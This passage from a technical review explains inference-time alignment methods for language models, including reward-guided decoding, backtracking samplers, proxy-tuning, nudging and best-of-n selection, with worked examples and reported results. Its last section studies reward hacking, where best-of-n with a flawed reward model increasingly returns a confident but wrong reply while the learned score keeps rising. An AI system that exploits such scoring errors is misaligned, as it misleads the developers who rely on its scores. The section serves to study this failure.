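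ARGS was tested on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies in a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This figure is weak evidence of better replies, because the same reward model was used to steer the text and to score it. GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply better than or equal to the greedy reply for 64.33 per cent of 300 prompts, and worse for the other 35.67 per cent.

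As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward. With exact values for V, stronger steering could never lower the expected reward, so the decline suggests that the scores for partial responses predicted the final score poorly.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why this can happen in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Bradley-Terry training compares only the scores of complete responses, and they prove that a reward model can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still give fragments any scores at all. For example, it could give every unfinished response a score of zero and every complete response the correct reward, and the decoder would then follow the base model until the last token. A real network probably gives many fragments reasonable scores by generalising, but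 its training doesn't ensure this.

To fix this, PARGS trains the reward model on prefixes, assuming that each prefix of a preferred response is better than the equally long prefix of the rejected one. With enough data, the score difference between two prefixes then reflects how often a completion of the first beats a completion of the second. In the two-token example, a reply that starts with b has a reward of either 2 or 0. It beats a reply that starts with a 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, or 69 per cent on average, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score difference of 0.80.

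The next table compares four scorers on the two-token example at β = 1, assuming each has learned its target perfectly. The base model has a 5 per cent chance of producing the reply with a reward of 2.

| What the scorer returns for an unfinished reply | Chance of starting with b | Chance of the reply with reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero until the last token | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Score fitted to prefix comparisons | 0.199 | 0.175 |
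| Mean reward of completions | 0.232 | 0.204 |
| Soft value (exact) | 0.318 | 0.280 |

Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS's next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for each prefix length. They accept this approximation because the exact calculation is intractable. On three text-generation datasets, PARGS outperformed ARGS and controlled decoding and roughly matched models fine-tuned with PPO and direct preference optimisation.

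A later comparison was less favourable. Chittepu and colleagues tested ARGS, PARGS, CD-Q and best-of-n on two models with 3 billion parameters, using 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset. When separate reward and cost models judged the Llama model's replies, best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the inference-time methods. All three token-level methods made the model's replies less helpful, though also less harmful. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CD-Q did much better than ARGS and PARGS. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to CD-Q's training target, the expected future reward. PARGS instead assumes that every prefix of a preferred response is also preferable. This is often false, for example when a response fails only in its last sentence.

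ARGS and PARGS are also slow because they call the reward model once for each candidate token. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, reports that methods of this kind took an average of 19.4 seconds per summary, compared with 2.99 seconds using a redesigned reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in a single call.

### How guidance reaches rare responses

On ordinary helpfulness, then, best-of-n has usually done better than token-level guidance. The case for guidance is strongest when the wanted response is rare.

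Suppose only one reply is acceptable, it is ten tokens long, and the base model gives each of its tokens a probability of one half. The reply has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so best-of-n needs about 710 samples for an even chance of drawing it and about 4,700 for a 99 per cent chance. A decoder with a perfect scorer picks the right token at every step and writes the reply in a single pass. Each step doubles the right token's probability, and as in symbol-by-symbol selection, the ten doublings multiply to make the reply 1,024 times as likely.

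Rohatgi and colleagues express this difference through coverage, measured by the largest density ratio between the target and the base model. Sampling complete responses takes time proportional to this ratio for a whole response. Sampling step by step with exact values takes time proportional to the number of steps, H, times the largest ratio at any single step. The whole-response ratio can be 2^H even when the largest single-step ratio is only 2.

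The saving depends entirely on the scorer, which must predict from the first token that this opening can lead to the good reply. If the scorer learns from the base model's completions, as in CD-FUDGE, the good reply would appear only once in every 1,024 training samples. Guidance therefore moves much of the search from each request to the scorer's training. This is worthwhile if many requests share the scorer, or if the scorer can generalise from common responses to rare ones.

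FUDGE's couplets are an example of the second case. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million passages generated by GPT-2 Medium. The passages contained practically no correct couplets, but each property was common enough on its own for a predictor to learn it. Adding the three predictors' log-probabilities during decoding then steered the model to lines with all three properties. The base model's 154 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1 per cent, but FUDGE's 44 per cent would still be a large increase.

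Guidance is therefore better suited to an unusual preference that combines several features the base model sometimes produces separately. If the preference depends on a single feature the model almost never produces, the scorer has little to learn from.

### How scorer errors compound, and how backtracking corrects them

A guided decoder uses its scorer at every step, so small errors can add up. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of an error that ruins the response, a ten-token response has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding such an error, and a 200-token response has less than a 2 per cent chance.

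Rohatgi and colleagues show that even mild scoring errors can accumulate. In their first example, the base model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target excludes every string that contains *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates each prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the decoder never writes *c*, but it picks *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. The total variation distance between its output and the target grows from about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters to 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

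In the second example, the scorer's values are correct but arrive one step late. The base model writes random strings of 0s and 1s, and the reward is the proportion of 1s. The exact decoder would choose 1 about 73 per cent of the time. The delayed scorer's values are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they don't yet take the new token into account. Both candidates therefore get the same value, and the decoder chooses 1 only half the time, like the base model.

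A late score can still help a program that can undo its last choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves back and forth through a tree of unfinished responses. From a prefix s, it can add a token v, with weight π_ref(v | s) · V̂(sv), where V̂ is the scorer's estimate of V. It can also delete the last token, with weight V̂(s). Half the time it stays where it is, which ensures that the walk converges to a stable distribution. Otherwise, it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights.

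We can prove that this corrects the scorer's errors. Multiplying all the weights at s by π_ref(s) doesn't change the probability of any move, but it gives the move from s to sv the same weight as the move back, π_ref(sv) · V̂(sv). In a walk with this symmetry, the long-run share of time spent at a point is proportional to the total weight of the moves from it. The only move from a complete response y is backwards. If the program uses the true reward for complete responses, that move has weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the response's unnormalised probability under the tilt. The walk therefore visits complete responses in proportion to their tilted probabilities, whatever errors the scorer makes on unfinished ones.

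In the two-token example, a scorer based on mean reward would give b a value of 2.72 instead of 4.19. Ordinary guided decoding would then start 23.2 per cent of replies with b, instead of the correct 31.8 per cent. Among the complete replies that VGB visits, the share starting with b is correct in the long run.

The correction takes a lot of computation. If the scorer is always within a constant factor of the truth, the number of steps per run grows roughly as H², where H is the response length in tokens. For a 200-token response, H² is 40,000, whereas ordinary decoding takes 200 steps. Because a run may end on an unfinished response, the total grows as H³, though Rohatgi and colleagues say a refinement can reduce this to H². If the scorer is accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

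In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues save time by stopping at the first complete response, which can bias the output. In the two-token example with the mean-reward scorer, the program would then start with b 26.8 per cent of the time. They asked Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of test-case lengths better than ordinary guidance did, with an error of 70 against 92. The two methods performed similarly on the types of test case and the share of distinct outputs. The benefits generally required extra computation, and no experiment involved long responses from a large model.

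Rohatgi and colleagues also identify scorers whose errors don't compound. If each prefix's score equals the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, the scorer is exact for some slightly different reward, and the decoder samples exactly from the tilt for that reward. The ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to its base model's always has this property.

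### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo limits the damage from scorer errors by developing N partial responses in parallel. The base model extends each response by one step, which may be a token or a sentence. The program weights each response by its new score divided by its previous one, then draws N of them with replacement in proportion to these weights, which tends to copy promising responses and drop weak ones. The final step uses the true reward, and the program then returns one of the N responses at random.

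Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study how accurate the scorer must be, using its Bellman error, which is how far a prefix's score departs from the average score of its one-step extensions. If this error is at most of order 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows as a power of T instead of exponentially. For T = 200, this means a relative error of around half a per cent per step, ignoring constants. They also prove that guiding a single response cannot come arbitrarily close to the target distribution unless the scorer is perfect.

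Sequential Monte Carlo can only copy from the N partial responses it has sampled. If a good answer requires a token with a probability of one in a million at some step, 100 partial responses will almost certainly not include that token, however highly the scorer would have rated it.

### Cheaper sampling and higher temperatures

Rejection sampling can also follow the exact rule. The program proposes a token from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where v is the token's soft value divided by β and B is an upper limit on v. In the two-token example, B is 2, and the first token takes 5.6 proposals on average. If that token is a, every second token has a value of 0, but the program still rejects 86 per cent of proposals.

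In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by learning a separate limit for each prefix. With ideal limits, the first token would take 3.2 proposals, and a second token following *a* would take one. They tested the method on LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. For a fixed prompt, the method steered about as well as best-of-n while making 20 to 40 per cent fewer queries to the model.

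The method lets values exceed the learned limit in a small share of cases, and the user sets that share. The program always accepts these tokens, but they still get less than their full weight. A rare token that leads to a very good answer could easily be one of these cases, so a user who wants rare answers should set the share very low, even though this takes more computation.

A different kind of steering raises the sampling temperature T, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales. At T = 2, a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes only 10 times less likely. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, ask which decoder maximises pass@k while keeping the output varied and plausible under the base model. They prove that the best next-token probabilities are proportional to

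(p · exp(ηV))^(1/T)

where V here scores how likely the token is to lead to a correct answer, and η sets the weight of that score. At T = 1, this is the exact rule for the tilted distribution. If the permitted variety grows with k in a particular way, the best temperature generally rises with k too. Papagiannis and colleagues tried a practical decoder based on this rule with three models on two sets of programming problems, and it had the highest pass@k in all but two of the 18 settings.

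Papagiannis and colleagues also show that the scorer is unnecessary if a response's average log-probability under the base model rises linearly with its correctness. Raising the base probabilities of whole responses to a suitable power is then optimal, and ordinary temperature sampling usually comes close. Code may roughly meet this condition, because models tend to give working programs higher probability than broken ones. An unusual preference generally won't, because the base model gives the wanted responses low probability. A higher temperature would make those responses more likely, but it would do the same for every other improbable response, so the decoder would still need a scorer to tell them apart.

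## How does proxy-tuning steer a large model with small ones?

A guided decoder needs a score for every candidate token, and training a good prefix scorer can take a lot of data. Proxy-tuning instead gets its scores from a small tuned model, the expert, and its untuned version, the anti-expert. Both often exist already. The difference between their predictions measures how tuning changed the small model, and the decoder applies that difference to the large frozen model's predictions.

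### The rule for one token

For every candidate token, the decoder computes

steered logit = base logit + expert logit − anti-expert logit

and applies the softmax. Adding and subtracting logits multiplies and divides probabilities, so the steered probability is

q(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · [E(v | s) / A(v | s)] / Z(s)

Here s is the unfinished response, v is the next token, E and A are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities, and Z(s) rescales the products to sum to one.

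Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the large model almost never picks the one the user wants:

| | Wanted token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anti-expert | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 100 | 0.503 |
| Large model × ratio | 0.100 | 0.502 |
| Steered probability | 0.166 | 0.834 |

Proxy-tuning makes the wanted token 166 times as likely and runs each model once. Best-of-n would need about 180 samples to return the token as often, even with a perfect reward model. If the base model gave the token zero probability, proxy-tuning would leave it at zero, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero.

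Within the support limit, though, proxy-tuning can change the large model's next-token distribution a lot in a single step. The expert can raise the probability of a token before sampling, even one that the large model ranks very low, whereas the reward model in best-of-n can only score tokens that the large model has already sampled.

The wanted token's final probability still depends on the probability the large model gives it. With two tokens, the rule multiplies the wanted token's odds by a fixed factor, here 199, which raises them from 1:999 to about 1:5. If the large model had given the token a probability of one in a million, the same small models would have raised it only to about one in 5,000. Raising the DExperts strength setting α from 1 to 2 would give the wanted token in the table a probability of 97.5 per cent.

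### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The rule comes from DExperts, in which Liu and colleagues used two tuned models with opposite tendencies. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million comments that human raters had judged harmless and another on about 160,000 toxic ones. When GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of a harmless prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 0.520. Steering with α = 2 reduced this to 0.128 with tuned models as large as the base model and to 0.118 with the smallest tuned models, which made the text somewhat less fluent.

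Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the contrast between the two models. The harmless expert on its own still produced a toxic continuation for 46 per cent of prompts. Even experts tuned on only about 650 comments, which took around three minutes on one GPU, reduced toxicity about as much as the strongest competing method. A community with a few hundred examples of what it wants to avoid could probably tune its own experts.

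Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning use the untuned small model as the anti-expert, so the ratio isolates the effect of tuning. Liu and colleagues note in their proxy-tuning paper that the result also equals the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models. On this reading, the small tuned model supplies the behaviour, and the large model adds the benefit of its more extensive pretraining.

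### The log-ratio as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrive at the same rule from reinforcement learning. Suppose that tuning has turned the anti-expert into the tilted distribution for some reward r, so that E(y) = A(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_A for each complete response y. Taking logarithms gives

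ln[E(y)/A(y)] = r(y)/β − ln Z_A

The log-ratio of the two models therefore equals the reward, up to scale and a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. This holds even if developers tuned the model on example answers without any reward, because the tuned model is the exact solution for the reward defined as r(y) = β · ln[E(y)/A(y)]. Mitchell and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward.

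Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, ln[E(v | s)/A(v | s)]. In the ideal case, each term equals the change in soft value (the expected reward under the tilt minus its KL penalty) from adding that token, measured in units of β. In the previous section's two-token example, the base model started with b 10 per cent of the time and the exact tilt 31.8 per cent, so the log-ratio is ln 3.18 = 1.157. The soft value rose by the same amount, from 0.277 before the first token to 1.434 after b.

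A pair of tuned and untuned models can therefore score unfinished text, which an ordinary reward model does not learn to do. Zhou and colleagues use the running total of the log-ratio as both the reward so far and an estimate of the value of continuing. These scores are imperfect because a real tuned model only approximates the optimum for what people want, and the log-ratio also gives higher scores to any habits the model picked up by accident during tuning.

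Implicit rewards can be combined at inference time. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their log-ratios with weights λ and 1 − λ. As judged by GPT-4, changing λ moved the replies smoothly between the two goals without further training. The same mixtures gave a better trade-off when applied to a 70-billion-parameter base model than to the 7-billion-parameter one. A single frozen model could therefore serve different users with different values of λ.

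### When the result differs from the tilted distribution

If the small tuned model were the exact optimum for a reward, the large model's own tilted distribution for that reward would be π_ref(y) · E(y)/A(y), divided by one constant for all responses. Proxy-tuning rescales at every token instead. Over a whole response, it gives

q(y) = π_ref(y) · [E(y)/A(y)] / [Z(s₁) · Z(s₂) · …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive prefixes. The two distributions agree only if the product of the step constants is the same for every response. This always holds for one-token responses. It also holds if the base model is the anti-expert itself, because each Z(s) is then the sum of the expert's probabilities, which is one. When a different, larger model takes the anti-expert's place, the sums usually vary from prefix to prefix.

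Suppose a response can start with token a or token b, and the large model picks each half the time. The small models agree about the first token and about everything that follows a, so the ratio of their probabilities there is 1. After b, the next token is "good" or "bad". The probability of "good" is 0.5 under both the large model and the expert, and 0.1 under the anti-expert.

| Method | Starts with b | Writes "b good" |
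|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Proxy-tuning | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Tilt over whole responses | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The step constant after b is 0.5 × (0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) = 2.78, and the tilt over whole responses multiplies the weight of b by this factor. Proxy-tuning leaves this factor out when choosing the first token. The small models' preferences between a and b reflect how the small model would continue, but the large model is five times as likely as the anti-expert to finish b well. An expert may therefore steer a large model away from openings that only the small model would handle badly.

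Mitchell and colleagues accept the token-by-token version because the single constant for whole responses is intractable. The formula also suggests a correction, which is to draw several steered responses and choose among them with probabilities proportional to the product of each one's step constants. The decoder has already computed these constants, but drawing several responses would take several times as much computation, and the correction would work well only if the products didn't vary too much.

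Researchers who later used the same arithmetic to transfer reasoning also considered the mismatch between models. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a small model trained for long chains of reasoning to steer a large one that lacks this training. One version further trains the small model on preference pairs sampled from both models, so that its training data includes the kind of text the large one writes. *RAST* (2025) measures how closely the logit differences from models of different sizes point in the same direction, as a possible indicator of how well the transfer will work.

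The small models may not be necessary. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the frozen model's errors on example texts to estimate how a training step would shift its logits, then adds that shift during generation. Adding to the logits multiplies the probabilities, so the support limit applies here too.

### What the Llama 2 experiments found

The main proxy-tuning results date from early 2024 and concern the Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues steered the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, with the 7-billion chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. They then compared the results with Meta's own chat models of the same sizes. The "gap closed" is the improvement from proxy-tuning divided by the improvement from direct tuning. The 70-billion model's scores were as follows:

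| Task | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Arithmetic word problems (accuracy) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Hateful prompts (toxic replies, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (accuracy) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| Misleading questions, open answers (true and informative) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

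Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed, on average, 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 70 billion parameters, and 91 per cent at 13 billion. The results varied widely by task. It almost matched direct tuning on manners and safety, and exceeded it on open-ended answers to misleading questions, but closed only about half the gap in arithmetic. The untuned models scored very low partly because they were poor at treating the prompt as a request, so much of the gap came from a problem that a small chat model can fix.

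In the 13-billion-parameter model's arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. On misleading questions, the words with the largest increases came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, with less effect on knowledge.

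Proxy-tuning did worst on programming. With a 7-billion-parameter code model as the expert, the steered 70-billion model solved 70.7 per cent of problems on one benchmark and 50.6 per cent on another, given ten attempts at each problem. Direct tuning reached 89.2 and 67.6 per cent. In three of the four combinations of model size and benchmark, the small code model did better alone than steering a larger model. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a domain. If so, attaching a specialised expert to a larger general model may bring little benefit.

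### Rare tokens, wanted and unwanted

Another Llama 2 experiment shows the effect of the worked example in a real model. Liu and colleagues tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that put the final answer after four hash symbols, which the untuned large models would hardly ever do by chance. More than 99.7 per cent of the steered models' solutions followed this format. Only the small expert had learned it, and its log-ratio was enough to make very unlikely tokens the most likely. Steering raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems from 9.6 to 53.9 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for direct tuning.

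An expert can supply facts as well as formats, though the evidence is thin. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 expert on news articles they had retrieved for the test questions, which concerned events after GPT-3.5's reported training cutoff. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, although the expert alone scored only 37.2. The test was multiple choice, and the method reweighted only the letters A to D, so GPT-3.5 never had to write an unfamiliar name or fact.

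The same mechanism can promote nonsense. Suppose the large model gives a meaningless token a probability of 0.001, the expert gives it 0.0001 and the anti-expert gives it one in ten million. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so the steered model writes the token about half the time, although all three models give it a low probability. Small models estimate the probabilities of rare tokens poorly, so such errors are plausible. Promoting a rare but wanted token also takes a large ratio, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

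Mitchell and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the small tuned model's own probability, before rescaling, for any token outside that model's most probable set. In the example, the meaningless token's probability would fall back to about 0.0001. The practical benefit was unclear, since factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a mild cutoff but rose to 0.352 with a stricter one. The support theorem also doesn't apply with this safeguard, because the probability of these tokens no longer includes the large model's probability as a factor.

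In their main experiments, on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, Mitchell and colleagues found that steering a large base model with small tuned models closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between a small chat model and a large one. Helpfulness improved less. GPT-4 judged both, and it agreed with human raters only 61 per cent of the time about whether an answer contained any factual error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and usually sided with GPT-4.

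### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning requires models to share a vocabulary, so it normally cannot combine models from different families, which usually have different vocabularies. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by making every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. A byte has 256 possible values, and an English letter takes up one byte.

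Their program predicts the next byte by considering every token sequence that could cover the text so far and grouping these sequences by the byte that comes next. Suppose the text ends in "ca" and the only tokens that fit are "cat", with probability 0.3, and "car", with probability 0.1. The next byte is "t" with probability 0.75 and "r" with probability 0.25. The program ignores sequences that the model's tokeniser would never produce, which keeps the number of possibilities small. Once all three models predict bytes, the usual proxy-tuning rule can combine their predictions. Generation takes several times as many steps because an English token averages about four and a half characters.

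Hayase and colleagues used this method to steer Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model from Meta, with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Small expert alone | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge, with written reasoning | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

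On arithmetic and general knowledge, the combination beat both of its parts by more than 20 points. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the small expert, so a developer who cared only about that task could have used the small model alone, with less computation. The table doesn't include a directly tuned Llama, so it doesn't show how much of the gap to direct tuning the method closed.

Weak-to-strong search also works across vocabularies. Zhou and colleagues used it with small models whose own win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were only about 10 per cent, and raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent and that of a GPT-3.5 model from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. But the method selects among the large model's own samples, so it cannot promote a token that none of them contains. In the worked example, four samples would include the wanted token only 0.4 per cent of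 the time, however large its log-ratio was. Byte-level proxy-tuning can raise the probability of such a token directly, but it requires the large model's probabilities.

### Nudging inserts words instead

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) combines a large and a small model by switching between them instead of multiplying their probabilities. The large untuned model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then writes one word, and the large model continues from there. Each time, the small model also drafts a short continuation, and if that draft finishes the response, the program adds it and stops. The small model can insert a word that the large model rules out.

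Whole words are the same in every vocabulary, so nudging works across model families and needs no anti-expert. Fei and colleagues report these average scores over 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge:

| Large model and small aligned model | Large, untuned | Small, aligned | Nudged | Large, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
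| OLMo 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On smaller samples of the same benchmarks, nudging also outperformed proxy-tuning in all three families, by 5 to 10 points. Nudging was almost 19 times as fast, but Fei and colleagues ran both methods through a programming interface without storing intermediate results, which may have exaggerated the difference. Nudging's biggest gain came on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words. The untuned 27-billion Gemma solved 6.7 per cent of these puzzles and the small aligned one 4.7 per cent, but together they solved 86 per cent.

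Proxy-tuning multiplies probabilities and nudging inserts tokens, so they help in different situations. In the two-token example, the large model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.999, far above any threshold, so nudging would never intervene and the user would never get the wanted token. Proxy-tuning would produce the wanted token one time in six. If the large model instead spread its probability over many tokens but gave the wanted one zero, nudging could insert it and proxy-tuning could not. Unusual preferences may often be like the first case, because a model can give a very high probability to what most people want.

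### Model pairs that got worse

Guidance from a small model can also make a large model's results worse. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested nudging on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using six benchmarks. Some pairs did much better than the untuned base model, while others did worse. When one Qwen model guided another, results were worse on every benchmark. On 100 questions that test for common misconceptions, the untuned Gemma-2-9B scored 0.58 alone, but 0.40 with nudges from a small Qwen model, 0.47 with a small Llama and 0.43 with a small Gemma.

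The pairs in which the small model intervened most often tended to do worst, especially when it supplied more than a fifth of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the small model may struggle at the same points as the large one. A wrong word then leaves the large model less certain about what follows, which triggers more insertions. Limiting insertions to 15 per cent of tokens lowered arithmetic scores for all four pairs tested, in one case from 0.54 to 0.46, so frequent intervention seems to be more a result of the small model's poor insertions than their cause. Overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would fail.

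As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn. When the large model is uncertain, BlendIn takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities and picks the token with the highest result. The small model's weight is roughly its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities. Suppose the small model gives its most likely token 0.6, and the large model gives a different token its top probability of 0.3. The small model's weight is then about 0.67, so its most likely token averages at least 0.40, even if the large model gives that token zero.

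The measured benefits are small. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50 per cent, but that figure reflects a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts. On the full test sets, no gain exceeded 0.02 in the nine comparisons with nudging, well within the margins of error. With blending, Gemma-2-9B guided by Qwen still scored 0.42 on the misconceptions test, far below the 0.58 it scored alone.

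The weighting formula may explain part of this. When the two models favour different tokens and each gives little probability to the other's choice, the average follows the more confident model, which can be the small one even when it is wrong. Gan and colleagues suggest measuring the intervention rate on a small sample as an early warning, but acknowledge that developers still have to test each pair before deploying it.

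## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

The earlier sample counts assume that the reward model ranks every response correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, and best-of-n is especially vulnerable to them because it always returns the highest-scoring response, even when that score is wrong. A larger n gives the base model more chances to produce a good response, but also more chances to produce a bad one that the reward model overrates.

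### Why more samples can lower quality

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a base model gives three kinds of reply to a prompt:

| Reply | Base probability | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9599 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faulty | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty reply might be a wrong answer written in a confident, well-organised style. The reward model misjudges only one base reply in 10,000, so an ordinary test of its accuracy would probably not reveal the problem. Best-of-n reveals it as n grows:

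| n | Average learned score | Average true reward | Chance of the faulty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.789 | 0.779 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.819 | 0.724 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.926 | 0.294 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% |

True reward peaks at 0.786 when n is 147 and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising up to 100,000 samples. A developer who watched only the learned score would not notice this reward hacking.

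The main problem is in the tail of the base distribution, the responses that the base model rarely produces. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons of typical outputs, so it gets little or no training on rare ones. Its errors on rare responses can also be large without raising its average error on base samples much, because that average weights each response by its probability. Best-of-n sampling with a large n is more likely to include these responses, and choosing the highest score favours those that the reward model overrates.

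Selecting the highest-scoring response inflates its score even if errors are no larger in the tail than elsewhere. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both with standard normal distributions, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of only 1.77. Average quality still rises with n, reaching 2.29 when n is 1,000. It falls only if bad responses receive a disproportionate share of the highest scores, as in the table.

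Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a fall in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so they could compare the two scores for every selected response. For best-of-n, they fitted the gold score with the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL

and a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the whole gain is gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The curve describes their experiments and doesn't explain why the decline happens or whether a better selection rule could avoid it.

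### A limit on every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned these questions into a mathematical problem. An algorithm can draw responses from the base model and look up their learned scores and base probabilities, but it has no access to the true reward. Its regret is how far its average true reward falls short of that of some better policy, called the comparator. The problem is to determine how small the regret can be, given the quality of the base model and the reward model.

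They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on base responses:

ε² = average of (learned score − true reward)² under the base model

In the example, only the faulty reply contributes, so ε² is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01.

They measure the base model's quality by its coverage of the comparator π*. The coverage coefficient is the comparator's average density ratio:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*

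A comparator that always gives the good reply has C = 1/0.04 = 25. A lower C means better coverage, and C = 1 means the comparator is the base model. Because C is an average, it can be much smaller than the largest ratio. In the earlier four-reply example, the tilt with β = 0.303 makes reply C 77 times as likely as under the base model, but the tilt's coverage coefficient is only about 8.4 because it usually returns reply B.

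Together, the two quantities limit how much scoring error a policy can suffer. Write w(y) for a policy's density ratio. Its average absolute scoring error is the base-model average of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of w² times the average squared error. The base-model average of w² is the policy's own coverage coefficient, so

average scoring error under the policy ≤ √(C · ε²)

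A reward model with a small error on ordinary samples can have a large error on the responses a steered model returns, if those responses are rare enough under the base model.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem completely. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a case in which regret is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). More samples don't help, because the missing information is about the true reward.

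To see why, suppose that base responses fall into 25 equally likely groups and that the reward model gives all of them the same score, but one group is actually better by 0.05. The mean squared error is 0.05²/25 = 0.0001, as before. An algorithm cannot tell which group is better, and there is at least one group it returns at most 4 per cent of the time. If that is the better group, the algorithm gains at most 0.002, while a comparator that always chose from it would gain 0.05, which is exactly √(25 × 0.0001).

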